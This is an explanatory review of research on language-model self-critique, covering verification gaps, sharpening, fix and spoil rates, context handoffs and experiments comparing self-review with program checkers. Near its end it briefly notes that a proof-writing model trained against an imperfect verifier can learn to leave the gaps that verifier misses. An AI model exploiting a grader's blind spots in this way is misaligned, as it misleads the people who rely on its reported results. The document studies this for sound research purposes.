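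A pseudorandom generator shows how far time-bounded entropy can be from ordinary entropy. It is a deterministic program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer output of n bits. The output's ordinary entropy is only k bits, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits for any reader limited to polynomial time. Its epiplexity is close to a small constant, because such a reader finds almost no pattern to learn.

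This theorem applies to readers who don't have the seed. A model with the program and the seed could calculate the output, given enough time and no mistakes. Still, the result shows that a deterministic process can be unpredictable to a limited reader. Usable information is the better measure for choosing between checks because it always concerns a stated truth, Y. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity counts all the structure a reader can extract, whether or not it matters for the decision.

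### When checking is easier than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain by checking their own answers. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that verifies them, and J(f) the average score of f's answers. The verifier rates each answer y to a question x, and a weight function w turns the rating into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The reweighted generator, f_w, gives each answer a probability proportional to

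f(y | x) × w(rating of y)

The generation-verification gap is the improvement in the average score:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

Suppose a model writes a correct patch 40% of the time. When it checks its own patches, it approves 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 patches, it approves 32 correct and 30 wrong, so about 51.6% of the approved patches are correct, a gap of 11.6 percentage points over the original 40%. If it approved correct and wrong patches at the same rate, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score. Here it is 0.116/0.60, or about 0.19.

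A positive gap requires the model's answers to vary in quality and its ratings to favour the better ones. When developers train a model on its own approved answers, the new model must also reproduce the quality of the filtered set. This last condition doesn't apply to a pipeline that only picks an answer.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, was right 41% of the time, and checking its own answers added less than 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact can't check it either.

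Sudoku is the opposite case, since checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. On 4×4 puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% by itself, and selecting answers by its own ratings added 17.0 points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. The clues in these puzzles determine a unique solution, so V(M) is zero and every error is excess risk, which was about 98 points for the smaller model. Large excess risk therefore doesn't guarantee a gain from self-critique, because the model must also be able to check its answers.

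When one model generated answers and another verified them, the gap grew with the verifier's capability and shrank with the generator's, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. A model that reviews its own work improves in both roles at once, so a better model doesn't necessarily have a larger gap.

Song and colleagues also trained models on answers the models had generated and approved themselves, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for every model size they tried. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely gave. A gap of zero means that this verifier can't improve the answers further, but the errors may still exceed the Bayes risk. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't indicate how much a 2026 model would gain.

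### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that a model can't create information it doesn't already have. They attribute gains from self-improvement to computation that makes "hidden knowledge" easier to reach, rather than to new evidence.

They start with a self-reward, r(y | x), which is a score for answer y that uses only the model itself. It might be the model's confidence or its verdict as a judge. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards the answers with the highest self-reward:

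sharpened answer to x ≈ the y that maximises r(y | x)

The theory focuses on the simplest self-reward, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. A model can miss its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose its first word is "customer" with probability 0.6, followed by one of three equally likely endings, or "order" with probability 0.4, followed by a single certain ending. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces an answer with probability 0.2, but the most probable answer starts with "order" and has probability 0.4.

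Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known fast method always works. A practical approximation is to draw N answers and keep the one with the highest self-reward. In tests of seven models on six tasks, doing this with 50 draws often beat choosing the most likely token at each step.

Drawing and selecting works only if a good answer turns up among the draws. Huang, Block and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the probability that the model gives to good answers. If a good answer has a probability of 0.1, the chance that 50 independent draws include it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If its probability is 0.001, the chance is only 4.9%. The researchers prove that when coverage is sufficient, no method is more efficient in the worst case than fine-tuning on the selected answers. Reinforcement learning that deliberately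 explores unlikely answers can work even when coverage is poor.

Good answers must also receive a high self-reward. In the shop example, a model might be confident that "only once" means once per customer. The wrong patch then gets the highest self-reward, and sharpening makes it more common.

### Whether a test run is new information

Ao and colleagues list feedback from running code as an external signal, but by their definition a result is redundant if M already determines it. The argument that follows is reasoning from the definitions, not a result from their paper.

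Suppose M contains the patch, the test, all the library code and every input or setting that affects the run. The result W is then a function of M, so an ideal reader could predict it even if the program would take a year to run. Running the test therefore adds no information and leaves V(M) unchanged. It can still lower e(M), just as adding up the hours again can, and a computer makes fewer slips.

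The effect can still be large. Suppose 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong patches pass the test, and without the test the model can only tell that 60% of such patches are right. It ships everything, with an expected loss of 0.40. Now suppose the model predicts the test result by reading the code, and is correct 80% of the time whether or not the patch is right. It predicts a pass for 77% of right patches and 32% of wrong ones. Following the prediction lowers the expected loss to 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.32, or about 0.27. Running the test lowers it to 0.11. If M determines the result, the whole drop from 0.40 to 0.11 is a reduction in excess risk.

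If the expected result comes from a rule that isn't in M, a drop of the same size would be a drop in the Bayes risk. The shop benefits equally in both cases. The difference matters when somebody proposes replacing the test with a better model, because that model might learn to predict a run that M determines but can't work out a requirement that M leaves open.

| Check | What M lacks | What the check can lower |
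|---|---|---|
| Self-written test on code that is entirely in M | Nothing | Only the excess risk |
| Developers' tests that the model can't see | The results they expect | The Bayes risk |
| Run that depends on a live database or an unknown library version | The state of the environment | The Bayes risk |
| Release to a small share of customers | How the patch behaves with real orders | The Bayes risk |

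In the last three cases, the excess risk may also change. Many runs combine calculation with new information. A coding agent usually opens only some of a project's files, so even a test it wrote itself may reveal that an installed library lacks a function the patch needs. But new information about the environment may not settle the main question, such as whether the shop wants to reject a returning customer's code.

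### Whether the model's weights belong to M

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they hold whatever it knows beyond the prompt. Ao and colleagues include the shared base model in the common signal, B, along with the prompt and the retrieved text. On this reading, a fact stored in the weights is part of M even if the first pass didn't use it. Any error from not using it belongs to e(M), and another prompt or a second reading may bring the fact out.

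The weights are the same for every question a model answers. The Bayes risk is the minimum over all possible rules, including a table with the right answer to every trivia question. If the facts of the world are fixed, that table makes no errors on questions with a single right answer, so on this reading the Bayes risk is zero and all ignorance counts as excess risk. Re-reading would then appear to have enormous room to reduce errors on questions about which the model knows nothing.

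To avoid this, the average loss must cover different ways the world might have been, as well as different questions. The weights are then evidence about which of these worlds is real, because training on text from another world would have produced different weights. Under this definition, a fact that left no trace in the weights or the prompt adds to V(M), while a fact the model stored but failed to use adds to e(M). This too is reasoning from the definitions.

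In the trivia results from *Mind the Gap*, the gap alone can't show whether the model's weights lacked the missing facts, as Song and colleagues suppose, or contained facts that the model couldn't reach either when answering or when checking. If another prompt to the same model produced the missing answers more often than guessing would, that would be evidence that the weights contained them.

### Why a fresh context can help

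Many pipelines give the review to a new copy of the model that receives only a summary or part of the conversation. A real model may review better with this shorter context if its accuracy falls as its context grows, though an ideal reader would gain nothing from seeing less.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a task as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. A step fails with probability ε(c), where c is the number of tokens in the context. They measure its reliability loss as

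g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

The logarithm is natural, so if steps fail independently, the chance that the whole task succeeds is e^(−total), where total is the sum of these losses. A single agent's context gets longer at every step. A fresh agent starts with just the task statement and a summary, but each handoff adds a loss, h, for whatever the summary drops or distorts.

Their running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume that g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c and h = 0.02, which they describe as plausible values rather than measured ones. With 20 transactions, the single agent's losses total 0.56, and it succeeds 57% of the time. If four agents handle five transactions each, step losses total 0.28 and handoff losses total 0.06, and the success rate rises to 71%. With only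 six transactions, a handoff after the fifth lowers the success rate from about 92% to 91%.

If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, splitting the task never helps in this model. Anchan and Sen say this is the case where their model agrees with Ao and colleagues. The two results are compatible because passing on a summary can raise V(M) a little while lowering e(M) by more.

Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how a single agent's accuracy declined and how much a handoff reduced it, and from these predicted that splitting the task would start to beat using a single agent at about 10 steps. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They used one task and one model, and they ran nothing near 10 steps, so the crossover is untested.

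Other researchers have found that long contexts lower accuracy, though not on every task. In one study that Anchan and Sen cite, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as they did with short contexts. In another, accuracy fell with length even when the model had found the relevant passage. In a third, mistakes already in the context made further mistakes more likely, which is a reason to hide the first attempt from a reviewer. Some of these models are several years old, and newer ones may decline less.

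Handoffs can also do far more damage than in the ledger example. In a test by Ao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of exam questions correctly by itself, while a relay of two calls to the same model answered 41.2% correctly. A fresh reviewer who gets the original report and the patch avoids most of this loss, because nobody has summarised them.

### Why true information can do harm

An ideal reader can always ignore extra information. Xu and colleagues require this option in their definition of a predictive family and call it "optional ignorance". They observe that many machine-learning models satisfy it, often by setting some weights to zero so that an input has no effect.

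A language model in a pipeline doesn't have this option in the same way, because its weights stay fixed while it works and even irrelevant text in the prompt can influence its answer. In the exam experiment by Ao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.2% when it also had access to Wikipedia. Adding Wikipedia can't have raised V(M), so the excess risk must have grown.

Researchers can look for this effect in individual cases using pointwise usable information, which measures how much an input raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can be negative, which means that the model would have done better without the input. One negative value doesn't prove that the model misused the evidence, because even an ideal reader would become less confident in a sound patch that failed a flaky test. But an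 ideal reader's average over many cases can't be negative, so a clearly negative average shows that the model handles the extra input badly.

A pipeline could restore the option to ignore the extra text by running the model both with and without it. It would then need a way to choose between the two answers.

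## Experiments in which a model re-reads its answer with nothing added

A model that re-reads its answer can fix avoidable mistakes, but it can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers can't predict from theory which effect is larger for a given model and task, so they have measured it.

### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model to write an output, comment on it and revise it, with a separate prompt for each stage. The model could repeat the last two steps up to four times, and each revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and comments. The feedback prompt contained examples of useful comments, such as an instruction to replace a slow loop with a formula. The model had no tools and no extra training.

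The experiments covered seven tasks and three models. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First output | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Share preferred by judges | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a text that uses 20 to 30 given words | Share of the words included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
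| Grade-school maths | Share solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Self-Refine helped most with style and completeness and hardly at all with maths. Madaan and colleagues attribute the maths result to poor feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points.

"Self-Refine" tested how much a model's feedback on its own output mattered. On a task of inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 on its first attempt, 48.0 when it rewrote its output without feedback, and 56.4 when it rewrote with specific feedback. Rewriting without feedback therefore produced nearly half of the full gain.

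### Review without the answer key

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on three sets of questions: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds.

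They first stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the correct one, as the earlier studies had. Then they withheld the correct answers and let the model decide whether to keep its own. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a condition they did not report.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Review stopped by true answers | One round, no true answers | Two rounds, no true answers |
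|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
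| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

With the true answers, every score rose. Without them, no score rose, and some fell by half.

When a model revises only its wrong answers, even guessing looks like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two random guesses among the other four would fix half of the wrong answers, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

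GPT-3.5 corrected some of its errors on review, but on GSM8K it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. In one problem that it corrected, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first took off the quarter twice and gave a total price of $18. On review, it corrected the total to $24.

The wording of the review prompt explains part of the loss in accuracy. The standard prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried three other prompts, including one that said the answer could be correct or incorrect. Better prompts reduced the losses but produced no gains. With the best prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.0% on GSM8K, compared with 91.5% before review. Llama 2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round, depending on the prompt, compared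 with 62.0% before.

All models except GPT-3.5 answered samples of only 100 or 200 questions per set. GPT-4-Turbo lost 1.5 points on GSM8K after two rounds, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. Llama 2's losses are far too large to be chance.

### Faults in the early comparisons

Kamoi and colleagues found the same few faults across many papers, including the hidden use of true answers. For example, Reflexion, which has a model write reflections on its failures, generated feedback on HotpotQA questions by comparing the model's answer with the true one. Nobody could do this in practice, because a system that already had the answers wouldn't need the model.

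Another fault is a weak first prompt. Some studies asked a model to remove harmful content from its text but hadn't initially told it to avoid such content. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on the Self-Refine task that gives the model a list of words to include. The original first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, and GPT-3.5 included 53.0% of them at first and 61.1% after a loop of seven calls. Adding an instruction to use every word raised the first attempt to 81.8%, higher than the loop had reached with the original prompt. The same loop then lowered it to 75.1%.

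Many studies also compared several model calls with a single call. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. One round of debate, which used six responses, reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote over six independent responses reached 85.3%. With nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

The survey also lists tasks where self-critique should work. If a model names several politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately, which is easier than judging the whole list. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24, and simple arithmetic shows whether an answer is right. Kamoi and colleagues consider such tasks exceptions.

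Studies that find self-critique ineffective can be unfair too. Kamoi and colleagues note that most studies of self-critique used simple review prompts, and they ask researchers who report negative results to use strong ones. A better prompt might therefore have helped the models in the early negative studies.

### The break-even condition

Whether a review helps depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. After the review, the share of right answers is

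p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts right answers that survived, and the second counts wrong answers that became right. Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − p)f − ps

So review helps only if (1 − p)f > ps. If 1 − p and s are both above zero, dividing both sides by (1 − p)s gives f/s > p/(1 − p).

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and points out that it quickly becomes harder to meet as first answers become more accurate. The fix rate must be more than three times the spoil rate when 75% of first answers are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right. At 95%, a review that spoils more than about 5% of right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

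For example, suppose a review fixes 20% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 5% of right ones (s). A model with 60% accuracy gains 8 points from fixes and loses 3, so it ends at 65%. A model with 90% accuracy gains 2 points and loses 4.5, so it ends at 87.5%. The two effects cancel at an accuracy of f/(f + s), which here is 80%. If both rates stayed the same in every round, repeated review would move any starting accuracy towards 80%. In practice the rates would probably change, since the answers left wrong after one round tend to be harder to fix.

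Reitich applies this accounting to GPT-4's results on GSM8K. GPT-4 had 191 right answers out of 200 before review and 183 after one round, so it spoiled eight more answers than it fixed. Only nine answers were wrong before review, so it fixed between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. Even if it had fixed all nine, it could have spoiled no more than 4.7% of its right answers without lowering its score. In the version with true answers, GPT-4's score rose to 195, and because it never revised a right answer, it must have fixed four. If it also fixed four without the true answers, it spoiled 12 of the 191, or 6.3%.

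How often a review fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. When the prompt also contained material written by another model, it broke 100. If 90% of programs worked before review, a review that broke 7.8% of the working ones would have to fix about 71% of the others to keep the overall share from falling.

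### What newer models gain

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the basic experiment with newer models and got mostly positive results. They chose tasks where they expected a second look to be useful:

- SAT, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds (234 formulas)
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of hard reasoning puzzles (about 500 with open answers and 400 with multiple-choice answers)
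- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions (200 multiple-choice questions without images)
- the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames (200, 240 and 400 games)

For SAT and the games, the model reviewed and revised its answer in one step. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a critique and then a new answer. It had no access to tools or the correct answers.

Each cell below shows accuracy before and after review, followed by the fix rate and the spoil rate in brackets, all in per cent. The fix and spoil rates are calculated from the shares of changed answers that Stav and colleagues report.

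| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 (50, 6) | 17.0 → 25.7 (15, 24) | 27.8 → 26.5 (12, 35) | 9.5 → 12.5 (10, 63) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 (74, 0) | 28.8 → 31.9 (14, 24) | 35.0 → 34.5 (20, 38) | 11.0 → 13.5 (12, 77) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 (68, <1) | 35.3 → 47.0 (22, 7) | 39.0 → 42.8 (11, 8) | 13.5 → 20.0 (17, 63) |
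| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 (58, <1) | 38.2 → 43.4 (24, 25) | 42.0 → 47.8 (27, 23) | 16.5 → 23.5 (19, 52) |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 (100, 0) | 80.9 → 82.3 (9, <1) | 84.0 → 85.1 (25, 3) | 34.2 → 35.4 (16, 27) |

(The Gemini Pro row combines Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and BBEH with Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.)

Counting the games, review raised 31 of the 35 scores and lowered four. Nineteen of the gains were statistically significant.

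SAT is the clearest success. Finding values that satisfy a whole formula is hard, but checking one clause at a time is easy, so the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. The formula contains everything needed to judge an answer, so all the errors were avoidable. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* found that older models judged their own work poorly, even on problems that were hard to solve but easy to check.

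The gains on BBEH depend heavily on low starting scores. On the open questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite corrected 24% of its wrong answers and made 25% of its right answers wrong. It gained about 5 points because it started with many more wrong answers than right ones. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 80%, it would have lost about 15 points. Gemini Pro started near 80% and gained 1.4 points only because it made almost none of its right answers wrong.

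On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones during the review. Accuracy still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. This pattern may come more from new guesses than from correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers. If each question had five options and the model had switched its wrong answers at random at the same rate, it would have fixed about 19% of them, but it fixed 12%. Gemini Pro did better than random switching, but its percentages correspond to 17 answers fixed and 15 changed from right to wrong, a net gain of two questions.

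Stav and colleagues also asked two AI judges to rate 23 types of BBEH puzzle by how easy the answers are to check and how much reasoning they need. Higher ratings on both measures went with larger gains from review (rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning). Review raised scores by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4.3 points on movie recommendations. The ratings are AI impressions, so they are a rough guide at best.

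The games gave mixed results. Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275 with review, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word on the first turn. Mistral Large scored close to zero either way. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse. It changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high rate as a warning sign. But Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and improved, so frequent revision isn't always harmful.

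Two of the older criticisms apply to this study. It doesn't compare review with a majority vote or any other use of the same number of calls, so it can show that review improves a first answer but not that review is the best use of the extra calls. The first prompts may also be too weak, although Stav and colleagues checked that the review prompts gave no new information about the task. The first SAT prompt was only a request for values that satisfy all the clauses, while the review prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. The first prompt for open BBEH questions described the model as a "short-answer engine", which may have discouraged it from reasoning at length. A fairer first prompt would have included an instruction to reason and check the answer before giving it.

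### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their chain of thought and then go back over it, which is self-critique without a separate prompt. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark every line that proposed an answer. They counted everything after the first proposed answer as reflection.

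More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models used between 17% and 48% of their tokens after the first answer, but final accuracy was only 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than first-answer accuracy.

These figures understate the benefit of reflection, because most reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to fix. On MATH500, the easiest of the five problem sets, the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, improved from 95.2% on its first answer to 98.4% on its final one, eliminating two-thirds of its errors. On the harder AIME 2024 contest, it improved only from 89.6% to 90.0%. Some of the gain on easy problems may come from mislabelling, since human reviewers judged about 6% of the marked answers to be wrong in form or not answers at all.

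A direct test supports a modest benefit from letting a model continue after its first answer. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it reached a first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

Their definition leaves out any checking that happens before the first full answer. *FoE* (2026) suggests that this earlier checking is more effective. It sorts what happens after an error into true corrections, refusals to correct, and fake corrections, which look like corrections but don't repair the error. True corrections made up 67.1% of cases within a model's first solution. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals were more common than true corrections.

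### Small models that know the right answer

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic and logic questions. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it its own reasoning and the right answer, which a model doesn't normally have during self-critique. The model wrote a hint for solving the problem, which could not contain the answer, and then tried the question again with the hint.

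Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. The models retried only their wrong answers, so they could not spoil correct ones, and the gain depended entirely on how many wrong answers they fixed. Even this gain may overstate the benefit of re-reading, because some wrong answers would come out right on a second attempt without any hint.

Gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer. Many long hints were repetitive or contained unrelated statements. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan also found the same pattern in 100 examples of similar difficulty, which makes it less likely that hard questions explain the link.

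They argue that a model that fails when shown the right answer would also fail without it. This doesn't quite follow, because writing a useful hint is a different skill from solving a problem again, and a model might correct an arithmetic slip without being able to explain it. They also acknowledge that the result is specific to small models.

### Proofs and contest problems

Some of the best results for self-critique come from difficult mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline applied to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, given a different prompt, lists the proof's errors and gaps, and the model then revises the proof. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes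 repeated checks.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, without outside feedback on whether the proofs were right. When each model produced 32 solutions and selected the best, it scored between 21% and 38%. Selecting the best of 32 solutions is a much stronger baseline than a single attempt, though six problems is a small sample.

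Proofs suit this method because a reviewer can check them line by line. Repeating the review also reduces the chance that an error gets through because of one careless reading, as long as the reviews don't all miss the same error.

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added computation to the review. The system first checks the answer against the conditions of the problem, for instance by substituting it into an equation, and then checks the reasoning from start to finish. These checks catch different errors. An answer can satisfy an equation but be incomplete because the problem asks for all the solutions, and a plausible argument can overlook a condition that substitution would test. If either check fails, the model revises the solution or the way it carried out the check, and a new solution must pass both checks from the beginning.

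The reviewer can use programs for algebra, counting and exact arithmetic, so this isn't a pure re-reading. But the programs use only the problem and the proposed solution, so they don't supply missing facts. Across 170 contest problems and seven model settings, average accuracy was 13.5 points higher than with the strongest published method that Zou and colleagues tested. Checking in both directions also did better than checking in either direction alone.

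Some of *BiVerify*'s advantage over one of the alternatives may come from using more model calls. That alternative sampled three lines of reasoning and chose the most consistent answer, while *BiVerify* allows up to four rounds of checking, each of which can involve several calls.

### Models trained to correct themselves

Training can change both the fix rate and the spoil rate. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method in which a model answers a question and then tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. Training rewards correct answers and gives an extra reward when the second attempt fixes the first. An early stage of training keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so that the model learns to revise instead of only improving its first attempt.

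On competition maths, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reviewed its answers. After training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% when it did the same. The rates below are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

| | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

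Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. If the trained model had kept making this mistake at the old rate, it would still have lost accuracy, because it would have changed 18% of all answers from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right.

A model trained with SCoRe reviews its work without help when in use, but its training depended on an outside check. The reward came from comparing its answers with the true ones for maths problems and from tests for programming problems. SCoRe therefore shows that a model can learn to re-read well when there is a reliable way to score its answers during training.

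*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains reasoning models on critiques they wrote themselves, then uses reinforcement learning to reward good reflection. The method similarly depends on known correct answers, which it needs to select the critiques, so it is limited in fields where such answers are scarce. Models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little, and training can also make a model so cautious that it tries to correct sound reasoning.

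Ordinary training on maths problems seems to have much less effect on revision. When Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, first answers had improved by 4.6 points in the larger model and 7.7 in the smaller one, but the contribution of reflection had grown by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. They also trained models on solutions in which a wrong answer is later corrected. These models were no better at fixing their own wrong answers than models trained on solutions that were right from the start. The examples may have taught the models to imitate the wording of a correction, whereas SCoRe rewarded the correction itself.

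Kamoi and colleagues found that earlier methods of training models on written feedback worked with enough data, but many used more than 100,000 examples written by people or stronger models. Some studies also trained the reviewer more than the writer, so part of the gain may come from better training for the task itself, which would have improved the first answer too.

Proofs are harder to reward than numerical answers because a wrong argument can end with a true statement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on proofs scored by human experts. They then trained a model to write proofs, rewarding it according to the verifier's scores and for judging its own work accurately. This taught the model not to claim that a flawed proof was complete. The outside information came from the experts' scores. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of gap, training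 can teach the model to leave that gap in its proofs.

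## Experiments that replace the model's own critique with an outside check

An experiment can separate the value of a check from the skill of the generator by using the same model to generate answers and changing only what judges them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati did this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They chose puzzles whose solutions a short program can check from the rules alone. A real pipeline could use such a program because it doesn't need the correct answer in advance. Some early studies of self-correction did need the correct answer, because they used it to decide when the model should stop revising.

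### Four puzzles and two judges

The puzzles were the Game of 24, graph colouring and two versions of a planning task, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the model gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans the moves that rearrange blocks into a target pattern. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic but replaces the usual names with unrelated words, such as "succumb" for one of the actions.

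In the self-critique version, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the answer, its critique went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts. The process ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or after 15 rounds. In the other version, a program judged the answers. Depending on the puzzle, a maths library evaluated the expression, a short loop compared the colours at both ends of every connection, or a plan validator followed the moves. On such puzzles, these programs never pass a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

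The table shows the percentage of 100 puzzles solved. The program gave one of three levels of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. The Game of 24 has no third level because there is only one error to report.

| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Program, "wrong" only | Program, first error | Program, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – |
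| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Self-critique lowered the score on three puzzles and raised it on Blocksworld. An external checking program raised it on all four, even when the only feedback was that the last answer was wrong.

GPT-4's errors as a judge explain much of the difference. Stechly and colleagues measured them on larger sets of proposed solutions:

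| Puzzle | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring and then replaced it with a worse one. Its overall accuracy of 72.4% as a judge is misleading because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong, and rejecting all 500 would have been 76.4% accurate.

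In the Game of 24, self-critique failed for a different reason. GPT-4 judged these expressions fairly well, but few of its first answers were right. At the rates in the table, 100 first answers would include five right ones, and GPT-4 would accept four of them. It would also accept about ten of the 95 wrong ones, ending the loop with a wrong answer each time. Most of the answers it approved in the first round would therefore be wrong.

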